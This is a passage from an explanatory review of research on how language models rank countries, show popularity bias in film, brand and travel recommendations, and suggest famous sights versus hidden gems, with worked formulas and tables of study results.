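Portugal beats Ghana on two of the three standards, Ghana beats Japan on two, and Japan beats Portugal on two. Each standard gives a consistent ranking, but together they produce the cycle in the table above. If the model's probabilities for each pair reflected this two-to-one split, a temperature of 0.1 would raise the odds to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. The cycle would then appear in almost every run, and an auditor who checked only whether the answers repeat would miss it.

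This explanation suits questions about vibes, which leave the standard open, but it doesn't explain all of Chawla and colleagues' results. On the factual question of which of two cities has more people, the small model OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings. OLMo probably doesn't have five standards for counting people, so patchy knowledge is a better guess. Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks.

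The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles, while Chawla and colleagues also counted milder inconsistencies, and a model can have few cycles but many milder inconsistencies. Coherence is also weak evidence of an opinion. A model that ranked countries by how often English text mentions them, whatever the question, would never produce a cycle.

### Permission to decline

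*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenged the result about the value of lives by asking GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions. When the model answered on a four-point scale on which every answer favoured one country, a clear hierarchy appeared, as it had for Mazeika and colleagues. When the scale also had a midpoint, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", meaning that they depend largely on how the question is asked.

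Other formats have similar problems. Five models answered 180 survey questions with the options listed in ascending or descending order and written as numbers or words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between two countries' answers.

The experiment on lives shows that a forced scale can produce a hierarchy that the model wouldn't otherwise express, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o has no leaning. Developers train chatbots to avoid offence, and "No preference" is an inoffensive answer to a question about whose life matters more. A neutral answer can hide a slight leaning, as in the near-identical morality ratings that Manvi and colleagues got from GPT-4 Turbo. Forcing the model to choose can also exaggerate a leaning. Lives are an extreme case, and the same model might give neutral answers much less often when comparing bread.

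Adding a neutral option can introduce another position effect. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that reordering the answer options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items. The overall abstention rate hardly changed, so it would not have revealed these switches.

The place audit offered no neutral option, but GPT-4o-mini sometimes declined to choose. Some replies were "None" or "Neither", and others discussed both places for more than 500 words. Asked whether Australia or South Korea had better sushi, it once answered "Japan". Kerche and colleagues' figure of about 16% for ties and refusals combines these replies with the pairs in which each country won once, although a refusal may reflect safety training and a split pair may reflect a position effect or a real tie.

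Stinginess had one of the highest combined rates of any topic, so the ranking that names North Korea the stingiest country is among the least complete. The rankings for safety and political stability are more complete, but a model may answer those questions readily because it was trained to treat them as acceptable rather than because it has better grounds for an answer.

### From a forced choice to an ordinary answer

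These tests rule out the most extreme version of the objection, that a model invents its answers from nothing. Invented answers would not consistently put rich countries above poor ones across many questions, whichever was listed first. More plausibly, the model has many slight leanings from associations in its training, and a forced choice at a low temperature turns them into definite answers.

A model's forced choices can predict some of its answers to open questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option with the highest value on the scale fitted to their forced choices.

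Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models produce better work for outcomes they rank highly, and found no effect. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges preferred texts written for an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking to texts written for one near the bottom 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Simply urging the model to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. This result counts more against claims that models pursue what they rank highly than against rankings of places, because recommending a city resembles choosing one more than writing an essay does.

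A forced ranking supports a claim about a model's associations under a particular prompt. For example, when Kerche and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini in English which country has better bread, and required it to name one, the model favoured France more consistently than any other country. To support the different claim that ChatGPT tells its users France has the best bread, researchers would need to ask the question as users ask it, at ordinary settings and with freedom to answer "it depends", and count how often France appears over many repetitions. The place audit includes only one open conversation, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

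## Popularity bias: what it is, where it comes from and when it is an error

*Popularity bias* means recommending well-known items more often than in a stated *baseline*, the distribution of recommendations that the researcher takes as the standard. If a model names the Colosseum in nine out of ten answers about Rome, that could be too often, about right or too seldom, depending on the baseline. Two researchers with different baselines can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same answers.

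### Ten sights and two baselines

An invented city has ten sights, A to J, which draw 5, 2, 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 million visits a year. Whenever someone asks for the three best sights, the model names A, B and C, so each of them gets a third of all recommendations. Two possible baselines are equal exposure, under which every sight would get 10%, and each sight's share of actual visits.

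| Sight | Equal exposure | Share of visits | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 33% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| D to J together | 70% | 20% | 0% |

If every sight should get equal exposure, the model recommends A, B and C too often. If recommendations should match visits, it recommends A, the most famous sight in the city, too rarely and B and C too often, and it never recommends the last seven, which together get a fifth of visits.

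Part of A's shortfall comes from the list format. A list of three can name A only once, so no sight can get more than a third of the places. Any sight with more than a third of the visits will therefore look under-recommended, however strongly the model favours it. If users asked for a single sight and the model always named A, its share would rise from 33% to 100%.

The table doesn't show whether A is good. Popularity is a count of visits, purchases or mentions, whereas quality depends on a standard such as beauty or historical interest. Accuracy, which differs from both, means that an answer is true or, for recommendations, that it matches what the user ends up choosing. A model could name only famous sights and still be accurate if most of its users like famous sights.

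### Four measures

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) finds three ideas behind the existing metrics: how popular the recommended items are, how unevenly a system spreads its recommendations, and how far it departs from a user's past choices.

The *average popularity of recommendations* captures the popularity of the items themselves. If S is the set of recommended items, |S| is their number and s(i) is the popularity of item i, then

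average popularity = Σ s(i) / |S|

The average for A, B and C is (5 + 2 + 1) / 3, or 2.67 million visits. The average across all ten sights is 1 million, so the list is far more popular than a random pick. But half of all visits go to A, which raises the average weighted by visits to 3.10 million. The list therefore leans slightly towards less popular sights compared with where visitors already go.

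*Popularity lift* makes the comparison for one user. If R is the average popularity of the items recommended to that user and H is the average popularity of the user's earlier choices, then

popularity lift = (R − H) / H

For a traveller who has visited sights averaging 0.5 million visits, the list has a lift of (2.67 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 4.33, which makes it much too mainstream. For a traveller used to sights with 4 million visits, the same list has a lift of −0.33, which makes it a little obscure.

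*Catalogue coverage* is the share of all items that the system ever recommends. If I is the full catalogue, then

coverage = |S| / |I|

which here is 3/10, or 30%.

The *Gini index*, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly the system distributes its recommendations. With n items in ascending order, where r(i) is the number of recommendations for the item in place i,

Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) r(i) / (n Σ r(i))

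A Gini index of 0 means all items get equal shares, and values near 1 mean a few items get almost everything. Seven sights get no recommendations and three get one each, so the index for recommendations is (5 + 7 + 9) / (10 × 3) = 0.70. The index for visits is 0.65, so the recommendations are only a little more concentrated than the visits.

Coverage and the Gini index do not depend on which items win. A model that always named H, I and J would also have 30% coverage and a Gini index of 0.70, although its picks would average only 67,000 visits. These two measures detect a lack of variety, which often accompanies popularity bias but can occur without it.

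Averages can mislead when popularity is very uneven. If visits to A doubled, the average popularity of the list would rise from 2.67 to 4.33 million without any change in the model's answers. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, found that the numbers of ratings per film in their data best fitted a distribution with no finite mean, so a few blockbusters could greatly change any average. They averaged the logarithms of the films' popularity and subtracted the user's average from the recommender's. With logarithms averaged this way, doubling the visits to A would raise the list's typical popularity only from 2.15 to 2.71 million.

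Recommendations can have the right average popularity and still not suit the user. Someone who enjoys both blockbusters and very obscure films might get ten moderately known ones and want to watch none of them. Schirmer and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of popularity. If 80% of the films in a user's history have fewer than 500 ratings, about 80% of the recommendations should too.

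### Are language models more biased than older recommenders?

Zhankui He and colleagues compared GPT-4's film recommendations with those that people had made in the same conversations. In a collection of chats between paid workers, the most popular film made up around 2% of the human recommendations, while *The Shawshank Redemption* made up around 5% of GPT-4's. On Reddit, the figures were under 0.3% and around 1.5%. The people in the two collections had different favourites, but GPT-4 favoured much the same films in both. The researchers suggested that these films were the famous ones in its training text, regardless of what each community was watching.

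A year later, Lichtenberg and colleagues found *less* popularity bias in language models than in most of the older systems they tested. They gave each model the films a user had watched and asked for ten more. The older systems used collaborative filtering, which recommends films that similar users watched or that attract the same audience. In the table below, a popularity of 1.5 means that the typical recommended film had one and a half times as many ratings as the typical film in the user's history. The hit rate measures how well the ten recommendations matched films the researchers had held back from the user's record.

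| Recommender | Popularity relative to the user's own films | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 4.3 | 0.014 |
| Films with a similar audience | 2.6 | 0.282 |
| Films that similar users watched | 1.9 | 0.411 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 | 0.081 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.054 |
| Random films | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The language models were less biased but much less accurate, partly because they were given only one user's history while the older systems could use everyone's. The bottom row is a good argument against equal exposure as a baseline for films. People mostly watch well-known films, and a system that treated every title alike would recommend films with about one-fiftieth of the usual number of ratings.

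The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. He and colleagues measured how much of the output a single film takes up, whereas Lichtenberg and colleagues measured how popular each user's recommendations were. A model that gave everybody the same ten moderately famous films would do badly on the first measure but could do well on the second. Both results describe models that are now several generations old.

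*Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but added books and music. In its results, GPT-4's popularity bias can look small or large depending on the system it is compared with. The films that GPT-4 recommended had an average of 96 ratings in the data, compared with 100 for the most accurate collaborative filter, 182 for a list of the most popular films and 22 for a random list. The books it recommended had an average of 40 ratings, compared with 138 for the most popular books and 7 for a simple system that matched books by genre and author.

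Memorisation is a further problem for comparisons on films. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) describes earlier work in which models from OpenAI and Meta had memorised parts of MovieLens-1M, a standard collection of film ratings, and those that had memorised more also recommended better. Di Palma and colleagues cite a memorisation rate of about 81% for GPT-4. They and Lichtenberg used other editions of MovieLens, so some of the accuracy they measured may be recall of the test material. It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the measured popularity.

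Older systems don't always favour popular items either. Schirmer and colleagues trained a standard recommender on four datasets of films, beers and places in Tokyo. On three of the four, it recommended items that were less popular than the users' own choices. A finding that language models are less biased than "traditional recommenders" therefore depends a good deal on which recommenders the researchers chose for the comparison.

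### Brands and newer models

Much of the evidence on newer models concerns brands. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* records how often GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity named 50 brands in five industries. Larger brands tended to appear more often. But the rates within an industry were fairly even, with an average Gini index of 0.30, and in all five industries they were less concentrated than company size. The list format explains some of this evenness, because a brand can score only once per answer, however much it sells. Dmitrij Żatuchin, who wrote the study and is also affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, chose the ten brands in each industry by hand, so the figures may not hold for whole industries.

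In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about cordless drills, cruises, cat food, coffee makers and hiking jackets, with web search turned off. They compiled the competing brands mainly from market data to see which ones the models left out. They measured a brand's prominence by giving it 1 point for coming first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and nothing when it was absent, then averaging over repeated answers. A brand that comes first in half the answers and is missing from the rest scores 0.5, the same as one that always comes second.

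The models omitted many established brands, and Malthouse and colleagues found limited evidence that prominence followed conventional brand popularity. Prominence was instead associated with how often people searched for a brand and talked about it online. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, popular brands got more of the mentions, which seems to conflict with this finding. This may be because "popular" has several meanings. For example, a company that makes dependable drills can sell many of them even if people have little reason to write about it.

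*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that off-the-shelf models often show weaker popularity bias than traditional systems but may also amplify it. The film studies fit this fairly well. The films GPT-4 recommended to each user were not especially popular on average, but it kept recommending the same few titles.

### How training text favours the famous

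Popularity bias can enter when a model learns from text, when developers adjust it to human ratings, and when it searches the web. In the invented city, suppose that the training text completes the sentence "The best sight in the city is" with each sight in proportion to its visits. A model that learned to predict this text perfectly would favour famous sights only as much as visitors do, naming A half the time, B a fifth of the time and one of the last seven a fifth of the time.

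Real training text need not match visits, and models don't learn all of it equally well. They are more likely to memorise sequences that appear repeatedly. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) investigates whether this helps explain why models answer many different requests for news with the same popular items.

Researchers can rarely count how often a name appears in a model's training text, because most developers keep that text private. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also asked two OLMo models which of two items was more popular and combined the answers into rankings. The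 larger model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts, and the smaller model's 0.74. For places, the larger model's correlation was 0.86. Wikipedia page views, their measure of real-world popularity, had a correlation of 0.76 with the same counts.

These correlations are high partly because of how the sample was chosen. For each type of item, Mozafari and colleagues took the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned out of 5,000. Any measure that separates famous cities from unknown villages will correlate strongly on such a sample. The larger model's correlation fell to 0.51 within the most-mentioned group and to 0.31 within the least-mentioned group.

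The researchers conclude that the models' judgements follow training frequency more closely than real-world popularity. Their main results don't test this directly, because they compared the judgements and the page views with training frequency but not with each other. The study is good evidence that models learn how often their training text mentions things. But the models were judging which item was more popular, not which was better, so the study doesn't show how much they rely on this when a user asks for the best.

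### How human ratings sharpen the preference

The next step can turn a moderate preference into a near-certainty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate sample answers prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. They write the reward that a model receives for an answer y, leaving out noise, as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y) is the probability the model gave it before this stage of training, and α is how strongly raters prefer typical text. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request, and raters had marked them as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities.

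Developers don't let the model chase reward without limit. They penalise it for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. The probabilities that best balance reward and penalty are

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "in proportion to". If all the answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for each of them and drops out. The only change is then that every probability is raised to the power γ and rescaled so that the total is 1.

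If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, γ is 3. A model that favoured one sight over another by 60 to 40 would then favour it by 0.6³ to 0.4³, or about 77 to 23. Lowering the temperature from 1 to one-third would have the same effect. In the city of ten sights, the probability of naming A would rise from 50% to 93%, while B would fall from 20% to 6% and the last seven sights together from 20% to 0.5%. The raters in this example favour answers that name A only because they sound familiar, not because they think A is better.

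The condition that the answers are equally useful is important, because if raters can tell that B is the better sight, the second factor favours B and can outweigh the sharpening. The estimates of α also concern text in general, and an answer can recommend an obscure church in ordinary prose. The closest evidence for lists is a test in which Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state. The models named a few states, such as California and Texas, far more often than the frequencies in a large body of training text would suggest. The researchers also argue that asking for several items spreads the answers more than asking for one, so the effect should be stronger for "the best sight in Rome" than for "the five best sights".

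Human ratings can also have the opposite effect. Raters like complete and even-handed answers, and *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* suggests that this rewards a model for naming several plausible options. That would help explain the fairly even rates among the 50 brands it studied, although it didn't measure the effect of training.

### How web search brings in other people's lists

A chatbot that searches the web before answering often starts from selections that other people have made. A search for the best sights in a city returns travel articles whose writers have left out most of the candidates, and the search engine ranks some of those articles above others. The model then summarizes the articles. If five articles all praise sights A and B, and only one mentions F, a summary of what they agree on will leave F out, even though someone who had been there recommended it.

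Search seems to change which items win. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which ran without search, agreed with each other on the most-named brand more often than either agreed with Perplexity, which searches every time. All three agreed on 57% of the queries in February 2026 and 61% in September. But a different winner isn't necessarily less famous, and *The Popular Get More Popular* found the bias just as strong with search on.

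### When fame displaces the right answer

Popularity bias is plainly an error if a question has a correct answer and the model picks a more famous wrong one. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They kept each question and its right answer fixed and varied only the fame of the three wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. Every wrong answer was more famous than the right one in a "trap" version and less famous in a reverse version.

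In the trap version, the correlation between picking a popular option and being right averaged −0.86 across 22 openly available models on one set of questions. Much of that correlation comes from the design, because every wrong option is more famous than the right one. Accuracy is a better guide, and it hardly changed for some of the smaller models. Llama-3-8B answered 44.9% of the questions correctly when the wrong answers were chosen at random and 45.5% when they were famous. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

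Larger commercial models did lose accuracy:

| Model | Random wrong answers | More famous wrong answers | Less famous wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

These models scored six or seven percentage points lower when the alternatives were famous. Both models now have successors, and the size of the effect may have changed. Still, the experiment separates fame from truth, which isn't possible with a list of the best sights.

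### The defence that popularity is evidence

"Best of" requests usually have no answer key, and a model that favours famous items may simply be giving good advice. Lichtenberg and colleagues take this view of recommenders in general. They think it acceptable to recommend popular items more often, provided that those items really are more relevant to the user. Spelled out, the case for doing so looks like this:

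1. An item's popularity records the choices of many people.
2. People tend to choose things that they have some reason to think good.
3. If a recommender knows nothing else about two items, the more popular one is therefore more likely to be good.
4. A user who states no taste or standard will probably like what most people like.
5. The recommender should therefore name popular items by default.

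Di Palma and colleagues' results offer some support for the third step. They scored each system on how well its recommendations matched items that users had chosen. Giving everyone the same list of the most popular items scored 17 times as high as a random list for films, 23 times for music and five times for books. For films, it did about as well as GPT-3.5. But information about the individual helped much more. For books, GPT-4, which saw each user's favourites, scored ten times as high as the popularity list.

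This kind of test favours popularity, though, because it counts a recommendation as a success if the user chose the item, and people can't choose a film they have never heard of. The scores show that popularity helps to predict what people will pick, but they don't show whether people would have enjoyed something else more.

The first step is weaker for a language model than for a shop. A shop has sales records, while a model has text, and sales and mentions in text can diverge widely, as they did for the drill makers in Malthouse and colleagues' study. Mentions are the poorest guide to popularity for obscure items. Among the 200 least-mentioned places in Mozafari and colleagues' sample, the correlation between mentions in the training text and Wikipedia page views was −0.02, compared with 0.70 among the 200 most-mentioned places. So when a model ranks one little-known village above another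 because the first appears more often in its training text, the ranking may not reflect public interest, let alone merit.

The second step assumes that people judge for themselves. If visitors choose sights from these lists, visitor numbers partly reflect earlier lists. If two equally good sights start with 60% and 40% of the mentions, sharpening with γ = 3 changes the split to 77 to 23. If visitors followed those answers exactly and wrote about what they saw, and developers trained the next model on that writing, the split would become 97 to 3, even though nobody had found fault with the second sight. Real visitors have other sources and sometimes complain, so the effect should be much weaker in practice. Because of those complaints, popularity is still some evidence of quality, though perhaps more useful for avoiding a dreadful sight than for telling a good one from an excellent one. A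 sight may also draw crowds because it is free or next to the station.

The third step holds only if the recommender has no other information, and a language model often has more. Malthouse and colleagues found that brands missing from ordinary answers could appear once the prompt described what was distinctive about them. The models had learned something about these brands but didn't use it for a plain request. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant audit, the number of reviews predicted a recommendation much better than the rating did, although a rating is more direct evidence of quality.

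The fourth step is reasonable for a first-time visitor with one afternoon in Rome, who would probably feel cheated by a list without the Colosseum. It is less convincing for everyone else, because most people who ask about Rome have already heard of the Colosseum, so naming it tells them little. If a user writes that they have seen the main sights or dislike crowds, a model that still starts with the Colosseum has made a mistake, even though it is the most visited sight on the list.

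## Tourist recommendations: famous sights and hidden gems

Travellers who have seen the main sights often ask for "hidden gems". A *hidden gem* is a place that most people in some audience don't know about but would enjoy if they went. Both parts depend on the audience. Everyone who lives in Prague knows Vyšehrad, an old fortress above the river, but many tourists have never heard of it. Once a chatbot recommends a place to millions of people, it is no longer hidden from them.

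It is easier to measure whether a place is hidden than whether it is a gem. Pompejano, Laborie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Score for Detecting Lesser-Known Points of Interest in Mountain Regions*, rate places on four scales from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most obscure. D₁ measures how little international attention a place gets, D₂ how few photos and map edits it has, D₃ how little anyone promotes it, and D₄ how long it takes to walk there. With equal weights, the obscurity of a place p is

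S(p) = 0.25 × (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄)

For example, two mountain huts less than 3 km apart in the Pyrenees get different scores. The Refuge des Espuguettes scores 0.55. It has a Wikipedia article in one language and eight photos in a public archive, and it is a 24-minute walk from the nearest road. The Cabane de Labassa, which has no article or photos and is a walk of nearly two and a half hours from the nearest road, scores 0.90.

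The researchers put the Espuguettes hut in their best-known tier, "mainstream", although its Wikipedia article had only 816 views in a year. The article on the Cirque de Gavarnie, a huge natural amphitheatre in the same tier, had about 75,600. The tier boundaries are based on the 183 places scored in this small area, so a hut can be mainstream among local hikers and unknown to almost everyone else. The score can identify Labassa, a ruin, as obscure, but it doesn't measure whether the place is worth the walk. The weights are also provisional because local experts haven't checked them yet.

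### Plain requests

Unless people ask for something unusual, models mostly name famous places. For *ChatGPT and the tourist trail*, Mellors (2025) held 50 conversations with ChatGPT 4.0, each about 20 to 25 prompts long. When asked about "interesting travel destinations", ChatGPT typically named cities such as Paris, Rome and New York, often with the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and Times Square. The analysis is qualitative and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how much more often these cities appeared than others.

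Drápela's *The Algorithm Effect* counted how often models recommended each place. In March 2025, 84 volunteers in a university classroom asked five models about five Czech regions. They first asked which locations to visit. GPT-4o recommended Prague Castle, Charles Bridge and the Old Town Square to all 84 volunteers. In every region, each of GPT-4o's five most frequent recommendations appeared in at least 77 of the 84 answers, and the other models named much the same places. These answers varied far less than the restaurant lists for Bali described earlier, probably because a few sights in each region are much better known than the rest.

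In *Understanding How AI Chatbots Act as Gatekeepers When Recommending Destinations*, a master's thesis at the University of Arkansas, Carmack (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 15 travel prompts three times each, for a total of 135 answers. High-income countries accounted for 88.9% of the recommended destinations. Japan, New Zealand, Italy, Portugal and Iceland received a disproportionate share of the mentions.

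The 88.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline, since real tourists also often visit rich countries. But the five favourites leave out France and Spain, which usually receive the most foreign visitors. The recommendations may reflect what travel writers praise more than where tourists go. The answers resembled promotional writing: 95.6% recommended activities, but only 7.4% estimated a budget and just one of the 135 mentioned visa requirements.

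Two further studies find that models' recommendations favour advantaged places. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* reports that differences in how models represent places in travel recommendations and stories mirror existing economic inequalities. *Unequal Opportunities* (2025) finds consistent demographic biases in the US cities and towns that models recommend for tourism, relocation and starting a business.

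### An audit of 216 travellers

The most detailed of these audits had less clear-cut findings about fame. In *Destination (Un)Known*, Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues (2025) invented 216 travellers by combining eight countries of origin, three ages, three gender identities and three interests (sun and sea, cultural heritage, and wildlife). For each traveller, they sent three requests for five destinations to both ChatGPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They then checked the resulting 6,480 recommendations for six kinds of bias.

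| Kind of bias | Measure | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Cities outside a list of the top 100 | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| Geographic | Destinations in the traveller's own country | 22.8% | 34.6% |
| Cultural | Distance from the traveller's national culture | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Stereotype | Travel clichés per recommendation | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Demographic | Difference between the countries recommended to women and to men | 1.26 | 1.47 |
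| Reinforcement | New countries in a follow-up answer | 93% | 92% |

In the first row, at least half of the recommended cities were not on the market research company Euromonitor's list of the top 100 city destinations. But a place can miss that list and still be famous, so this result may be consistent with the other audits. Andreev and colleagues, for example, count Tuscany, Cape Town and Reykjavik as less mainstream suggestions. A request for beaches or wildlife will also tend to produce places that no ranking of cities would include.

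For every five cities recommended, DeepSeek named about 0.4 more from outside the list than ChatGPT did. Some of that gap may arise because DeepSeek tends to recommend domestic travel, and a list of international favourites leaves out most towns that people visit in their own country. For American travellers, 59% of DeepSeek's destinations were in the United States, compared with 4% of ChatGPT's. DeepSeek also went outside the list of the top 30 countries more often, but its choices there covered only 24 countries, while ChatGPT's covered 45. Which model is more adventurous therefore depends on whether one measures how often it goes outside the list or how varied its recommendations are.

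Andreev and colleagues conclude from an average of 0.9 clichés per recommendation that almost every recommendation contains one. The average doesn't establish this, because some recommendations may contain several clichés and others none. The models did repeat certain words, though, with DeepSeek using "breathtaking" 268 times and ChatGPT using "paradise" 151 times.

The demographic measure is zero when two groups receive the same mix of countries. For ChatGPT, it was 1.26 between women and men. Between women and non-binary travellers, it was 4.87 for ChatGPT and 8.77 for DeepSeek. Both models tended to recommend countries that are more accepting of LGBTI people to non-binary travellers. Some travellers might find this sensible, while others might resent the presumption.

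The last row is the most encouraging for someone who dislikes the first list, because both models mostly named countries that weren't in their previous answer when asked to refine their advice. However, the follow-up prompt ruled out one earlier recommendation, which made new countries slightly more likely, and a new country isn't necessarily a less famous one.

### Asking for quieter or less-known places

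Asking ChatGPT for something different did change its answers in Mellors's conversations. Phrases such as "off the beaten path" brought up Tbilisi, Medellín and Porto fairly often, though villages and little-known islands remained rare. A request for sustainable travel in the Mediterranean worked less well and often produced Santorini or Dubrovnik, both known for overtourism (more visitors than a place can cope with). Mellors concludes that ChatGPT has no fixed ranking of destinations and mostly reflects the assumptions in the question.

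In one test, asking for little-visited cities barely changed how often Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended popular ones. *SynthTRIPs* (Banerjee, Satish and colleagues, 2025) generated travel queries for a catalogue of 200 European cities, divided into low, medium and high popularity by number of Tripadvisor reviews. The researchers then gave queries to Gemini, with web search on, and told it to recommend cities from the catalogue. On average, 79% of its recommendations were high-popularity cities. For queries that asked for little-visited cities, the figure was 77%.

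About 59% of the cities in the catalogue were highly popular, so picking at random would have given roughly that share. Gemini's share was 18 percentage points higher, even when the traveller wanted somewhere less popular. One query asked for a "less-visited European city with historical sites and museums" in July on a high budget. The recommendations included Budapest and Prague, where July is peak season. Cities in the catalogue that met the conditions included Ioannina in Greece, Kars in Türkiye and Syktyvkar in northern Russia. Ioannina might suit this traveller, but low popularity alone is a poor reason to recommend a city such as Syktyvkar.

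The 77% may overstate the failure. Another Gemini model run wrote the queries from lists of conditions and sometimes left one out. In one example, the traveller should want an unpopular city with nightlife, but the query only asks which European cities have "a rich cultural heritage, historic centers, and local artisan markets". Experts judged that about 87% of Gemini's plain queries fully matched their conditions, but only 34% of those written in the voice of an invented traveller after the model had seen an example. If the 77% includes queries of the second type, the recommender often wasn't asked for an unpopular city.

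Drápela's second question was "Are there any interesting locations in (selected region) that are not so crowded?" This time the request had a large effect. Of the 25 places GPT-4o recommended most often, five in each region, 24 were not in the region's top five for the plain question. The exception was Vyšehrad, which appeared in 81 of the plain answers about Prague and 75 of the answers about quieter places.

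Drápela objects that some of the supposedly quiet places suffer from overtourism or at least have plenty of visitors. That is fair, but a famous place can still be "not so crowded" compared with others. Vyšehrad, a famous fortress, can be much calmer than Charles Bridge, so naming it in both answers may be reasonable. Vyšehrad would be a worse answer to someone who asked for a hidden gem.

The results differ partly because Drápela's volunteers asked for one thing, while many of the SynthTRIPs queries combined low popularity with a budget, a month and an interest. A model that handles such a query by matching the easiest conditions will favour big cities, which have plenty of museums and nightlife. A traveller who wants a quiet place will therefore probably do better to say so in a short request, though no experiment here has compared short and long versions of the same request.

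### The same gems for everyone

A model can give people who want quiet places a different list from the one other tourists get, but still give all of them the same list. Each of the 25 quieter places appeared in 48 to 75 of GPT-4o's 84 answers, or 57% to 89%. Nový Svět, a small quarter of old lanes near Prague Castle, appeared in 73. If a million people asked the same question and got answers in the same proportions, about 870,000 would be told to visit Nový Svět, and each might reasonably think they had found something unusual.

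This is likely because models favour the names that most often follow words like "a hidden gem in Thailand is" in their training text. If 500 articles call one village a hidden gem and two say the same about another, a model is more likely to name the first, even though the 500 articles are good evidence that it isn't hidden. Asking for hidden gems therefore selects places with a reputation for being little known. The label is also useful in advertising, and *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* proposes that travel advisers flag inflated claims about places that influencers promote.

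Some of the hidden gems in these studies are staples of travel writing. When Mellors asked for hidden gems in Southeast Asia, ChatGPT suggested Pai in northern Thailand, a regular stop for backpackers for many years, and called it "a serene escape from bustling city life". In a worked example from Banerjee, Satish and colleagues' *Collab-REC* (2025), one model answers a query for European cities with low popularity by suggesting Brno, Bologna and Porto as "lesser-known gems". Porto also came up in Mellors's conversations as a less touristy choice. Brno is a fair suggestion for many foreign visitors, but travel supplements have featured Bologna and Porto regularly for years.

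These are individual cases, and none of the audits measures how many recommended gems are already well known. Researchers could check by counting how often guidebooks and travel articles had covered each place before the model's training ended. Pompejano and colleagues suggest comparing models' hidden gems with the judgements of local experts, but leave this for later work. They also warn that publishing a list of lesser-known places can redirect crowds to them, whoever compiles it.

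### What a model can know about an obscure place

A model has very little to learn from when few people have written about a place. For the ruined hut at Labassa, its training data might include a name and a map position, but nothing about the state of the path or the roof. The model can still write a fluent recommendation, because it was trained on thousands of descriptions of other mountain huts. Web search can supply the missing details only if somebody has published a page about the place.

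Drápela's results show how often this goes wrong. A recommendation counted as wrong if the place was real but outside the requested region, or if it didn't exist. The table shows both kinds of error combined, then the nonexistent places separately.

| Model | All errors, plain request | All errors, quieter places | Nonexistent, plain request | Nonexistent, quieter places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 11% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
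| GPT-4o | 12% | 36% | 3% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 | 14% | 26% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 23% | 29% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT o1 | 69% | 85% | 43% | 62% |

The volunteers used all the models through a third-party website, and Drápela suspects that this spoiled the results for o1. Among the other four models, the average share of wrong answers rose from 15% for the plain request to about 28% when the request was for quieter places. Most of the errors were real places in the wrong region. Mistral almost never invented a place, so models don't necessarily make places up when they have little text to draw on.

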